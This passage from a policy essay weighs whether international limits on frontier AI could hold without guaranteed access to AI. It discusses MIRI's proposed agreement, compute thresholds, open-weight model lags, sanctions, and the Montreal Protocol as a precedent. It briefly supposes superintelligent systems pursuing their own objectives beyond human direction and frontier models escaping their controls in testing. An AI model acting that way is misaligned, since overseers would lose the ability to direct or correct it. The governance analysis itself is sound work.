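The loss matters more for some uses than for others. A stored model will summarise medical records just as well a year later. But a bank that uses it to find flaws in its software will be worse off each month, because attackers will be using newer models. The reserve could keep up while supply lasted if suppliers had to deposit each new model within, say, three months of release. A cutoff would end the deposits, and the country would then have perhaps a year to find another supplier before the gap became serious.

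Suppliers might prefer to deposit older models, which would reveal less about their latest methods. But a model that can help someone make a known biological weapon can still do so years later. And if free open-weight models catch up with the stored ones within a year, a reserve of year-old models gives a country no capabilities that it couldn't already download.

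## Could limits on frontier AI hold without access guarantees?

A country that can download a good model for free may not need guaranteed access to one. Some advocates of limits on frontier AI think the limits could hold without such guarantees. They argue that a coalition could stop outsiders by controlling the hardware, that states would hold back for their own safety, and that penalties could replace rewards.

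### Stopping countries that stay out

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the coalition in its proposed agreement can succeed without worldwide membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud services. This is its reply to the common objection that a halt in some countries would only let others take the lead. A country outside the coalition could not buy new AI chips, and its old ones would gradually wear out or become obsolete. It could rent chips located in member countries, but inspectors would monitor those for forbidden training.

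Large projects would also be hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Frontier training takes thousands of chips. A group of 16 H100s, the most that the proposed agreement would leave unmonitored, would need about two years to reach the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and member countries would forbid their own researchers to do banned work even abroad. If a country went ahead anyway, members would begin with sanctions, move on to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, destroy the hardware.

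The coalition could do all of this without outsiders' consent, so it would not have to promise them anything. This argument is probably right about most countries, because no government could reproduce the chip supply chain on its own within a few years. But MIRI's team assumes that the coalition includes the United States, China and their close allies. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The United States and China could use their control of the hardware to restrain everyone else, but that control doesn't give either a reason to accept limits itself.

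Better algorithms would also weaken the coalition's control. MIRI uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a result that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100s could finish in about nine days. MIRI would therefore ban much research on algorithms, but a country outside the agreement could continue it. MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through better algorithms. That is plausible for a country working alone, but less so if leading researchers moved there, which MIRI also worries about.

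MIRI's team still proposes rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial work, and poorer members would get technical help and pay less towards the costs. The team wants these inducements because each country that stays out is expensive to monitor and could host a member's secret research, and its firms might undercut companies that have to follow the rules. MIRI mainly argues that the coalition could survive some refusals, but its plan still relies on access to keep them few.

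### How far behind are freely available models?

A coalition could also threaten to withhold its models from non-parties. This threat is weaker if outsiders can download open-weight models that are nearly as good. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. Both estimates use an index that combines results from many tests.

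On that index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, scored 158.2. The margins of error on such scores are wide enough to overlap. The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Comparisons using only private tests, which developers can't easily train for, show a lag of eight to ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says more cautiously that closed models are less than a year ahead.

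A model several months old is good enough for many purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newer open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. A non-party would therefore keep most ordinary uses of AI if American companies refused to serve it, at least until its chips aged. It would miss the newest models most in fields such as cybersecurity, where an attacker may have a better model.

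Much of this alternative supply comes from China. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of language models in research papers, found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of open-weight use. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up nearly half. Researchers choose models partly because they are free and easy to modify, so the share may differ in hospitals or ministries, but the effect of any limit still seems to depend heavily on whether China joins. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, almost six times MIRI's limit. If China accepted that limit, the supply of new models like this one would largely stop, though nobody could recall the existing copies. If China refused, other countries could get near-frontier models without accepting any limits.

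### When the forbidden system endangers its own builder

A government that builds a nuclear weapon expects to control it. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that superintelligence would be different because it would pursue its own objectives and no human could direct it. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, accepts that military powers have a clear incentive to seek an advantage from such systems, but says no nation has an interest in losing control of its own military. If they are right, a state that understood the danger would not need a reward for holding back.

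This is the best reason to expect AI limits to need fewer guarantees than nuclear ones, but it applies only to governments that believe in the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state expects to gain 100 if it builds the system successfully and lose 1,000 if it loses control. It will hold back if it puts the chance of losing control above about 9 percent. A government that estimates 20 percent expects to lose 120 by building. One that estimates 2 percent expects to gain 78, so only a penalty or reward worth at least that much would stop it.

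Governments can also agree on the odds and still disagree about what to do. MIRI notes that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In the example, that estimate is just enough to make a state hold back. A state that gave the loss half as much weight would have a threshold of about 17 percent, so the same estimate would not deter it. A cautious state's restraint doesn't protect it from a disaster that someone else causes, so even a government that fears the system might prefer to race if it expects a less careful rival to build one regardless.

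Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, calls the extinction scenario science fiction. It argues that advanced AI is more likely to help people survive other threats, for example by designing vaccines against new viruses. A government that accepted this view would see a ban as a sacrifice, and access to today's models would not make up for it.

MIRI's researchers concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Since then the idea has gained some political support. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence, though these bills are not evidence of what the Chinese government believes. At the UN that September, world leaders called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building, according to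 *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute. The call for capacity-building suggests that governments worried about the technology may still want help in return for their cooperation.

Even governments that agree about superintelligence face the problem that nobody knows at what point a system becomes uncontrollable. Systems just short of that point may be controllable and extremely valuable, so each state has reason to get as close to it as it dares. MIRI's team expects companies outside the coalition to do this, because they would collect the profits while everyone shared the danger. Self-interest may stop a state from taking a step it knows to be fatal, but a workable agreement has to stop it earlier, while continuing still looks worthwhile.

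Access to AI goods and services does little to settle a disagreement about how dangerous frontier AI is. Access for testing might do more, because a government whose own experts have watched a frontier model escape its controls has a better reason to worry than one that has only read an American company's report.

### Penalties instead of rewards

Penalties have some advantages over rewards. If a reward works, the coalition has to keep providing it, but a threat that works requires little beyond the preparations. Penalties also avoid spreading AI capability, which every form of access does to some extent. In the earlier calculation, raising the penalty from 30 to 80 made a state join the agreement without any access.

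MIRI would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement, restrict their supplies of raw materials and sabotage any prohibited research. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat countries that seek dangerous technology. These precedents are discouraging, since MIRI's longer paper acknowledges that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years, but the AI ban must never fail if, as MIRI believes, a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

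Penalties would probably work better on a small country that trades heavily with the coalition than on China, much as nuclear sanctions seem to deter states that depend on the United States. The members would lose little by cutting the small country off, and it would have few ways to respond. China develops its own frontier models, makes some of its own AI chips and has already used its rare earths to win a suspension of American export rules. Goldstein and Salib want Washington to be ready to threaten China's trade. The threat might have some effect, but carrying it out would also hurt the United States. A military strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could cause a worse disaster than the one it was meant to prevent.

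China would also be hard to punish under MIRI's agreement. The Executive Council can call for sanctions on a party that has broken the rules, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against itself. Either country could still act against the other on its own judgement, but it could do that without a treaty.

Legitimacy is a problem even when the target is weak. Under Article XII, parties agree not to treat a proportionate attack on a dangerous AI project as aggression, and the attacker must publicly explain its purpose and say when it will stop. A non-party has made no such agreement. Under Article II, anyone who trains AI beyond the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A country outside the agreement could therefore face sabotage for training a model no more capable than the ones its citizens had downloaded in 2026. It might reasonably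 see this as two powers protecting their lead, which is also how the theory of great-power collusion describes the nuclear regime.

Resentment would make the limits harder to enforce. The coalition would rely on customs officers, whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services to find hidden chips, and governments that thought the rules unfair would be less eager to help. The coalition could also defend a penalty more easily if the penalized country had first turned down a fair offer of civilian AI. A credible offer can therefore make penalties more effective, even for a coalition that prefers to rely on force.

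### What the Montreal Protocol combined

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used both penalties and help. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty within a year after it took effect, and the treaty also provided for bans on products containing CFCs. A country outside the treaty could avoid these restrictions by showing that it obeyed the same limits.

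Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year received a ten-year grace period. China and India still refused to join. They used little at the time but expected to use much more as their people bought refrigerators, and they did not want to pay to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. Both asked for money and technology.

In June 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries by paying the extra costs of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the members promised to raise this to $240 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined.

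The amended treaty came close to an access guarantee. A developing country could declare that it could not comply because the promised money or technology had not arrived, and the members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the claim. Developing and industrial countries also had equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. Neither Article IV of the NPT nor MIRI's drafts give recipients comparable protection.

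The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes the treaty's success to trade restrictions combined with payments. The restrictions made it costly to stay out and stopped CFC production from moving to non-parties. Members had a reason to enforce the restrictions, which protected their industries from competitors that ignored the limits. As more countries joined, the market open to non-parties shrank until they were better off joining too. The payments brought in countries that would otherwise have lost by joining.

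The order of events suggests that the money mattered for China and India. They had turned down a treaty with trade penalties and a grace period, then joined it within two years of the decision to create the fund. But the trade restrictions were also taking effect in those years, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. China and India had large home markets and made their own CFCs, so they had less to fear from the restrictions than an export-dependent economy such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. Penalties would probably persuade smaller exporters to join a coalition on AI too, but the largest holdouts would probably ask for something in return.

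Self-interest also helped. Barrett cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by making the cuts alone, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. The United States therefore needed no reward, and it could afford to help countries that saw less benefit. No government has a comparable estimate for a halt to frontier AI.

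### Why substitutes made the bargain easier

Other chemicals could keep food cold, so a country could give up CFCs and keep nearly all the benefits. The fund could calculate each factory's cost of switching, and after the switch the country did not depend on the fund to keep the factory running. Companies such as DuPont could sell the replacements, which gave them a commercial reason to accept the limits.

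Even so, money was easier to guarantee than technology. One Indian company reportedly would have had to pay $25 million for the right to make HFC-134a, the main substitute in refrigerators. A promise to share AI would meet the same obstacle, because private companies own the models.

Inspectors also had the advantage that CFCs escape into the air, where scientists can measure them, while a secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. After 2012, the amount of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, fell more slowly than before. Researchers inferred that emissions had risen and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

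General-purpose AI has only partial substitutes. A hospital may manage with a specialised diagnostic model, but nobody can calculate the extra cost of doing without a superintelligence, because nobody knows what it could do. The leading AI companies would lose most from a halt, and they have no replacement to sell.

### Narrow bans and broad limits

How much a country would need in return for accepting limits depends on what the limits take away. The narrowest proposals prohibit only superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti describes a draft bill that ControlAI has shown to congressional offices. The bill would ban superintelligent AI but let other AI development for defence and competitiveness continue. Under such a ban, hospitals and banks would lose nothing they now have. They could use ordinary AI instead of superintelligence, and a government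 that accepted that superintelligence is dangerous would have little reason to demand guaranteed access to ordinary AI.

Enforcing even a narrow ban may require much broader limits. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before its developers train it, so MIRI's proposal would limit the size of training runs rather than what models can do. To enforce those limits, it would also put large groups of chips under supervision, ban the design of better AI chips and let the Executive Council cap chip production. The table shows how the need for assurance grows as the limits cover more.

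| Limit | What a compliant country gives up | What it would want someone to assure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence alone | A future system that nobody has | Evidence that rivals have stopped too |
| Cap on the size of training runs | New general-purpose models above the cap | Fair approval of useful work near or above it |
| Supervision of all large groups of chips | Control over its own data centres | Replacement chips, and redress if inspectors shut down chips that broke no rule |
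| Denial of capable models | Tools that its companies and public services already use | Continued service or an adequate substitute |

MIRI's exemptions keep its agreement out of the table's last row for members. Members may keep running existing models, and Article VIII encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general capabilities. Together with the exemptions for larger training runs, which either council member can veto, these rules could give a country that mainly wants better health care and industry much of what it needs.

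Open-weight models would make some of this access very secure. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models trained above its limit by mid-2025, and it accepts that governments could not stop people from using the many whose weights are already public. Stockpiling weights is unattractive today because newer models surpass them, but that would largely stop if frontier training stopped everywhere. A member would still need chips to run the models, and chips wear out, so it would depend mainly on the countries that make chips and the inspectors who decide how it may use them.

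That dependence could grow after a country had joined. If banned research continued in secret and made training more efficient, the technical body would have to lower its limits to prevent the same capabilities. The Director-General could lower them immediately for 30 days, and the Executive Council could then make the change permanent. A few years after signing, a government might need permission for work that had not required it before, and its chips would already be in monitored facilities. A government that expected this would want assurances about access before it joined, even if the initial limits restricted it very little.
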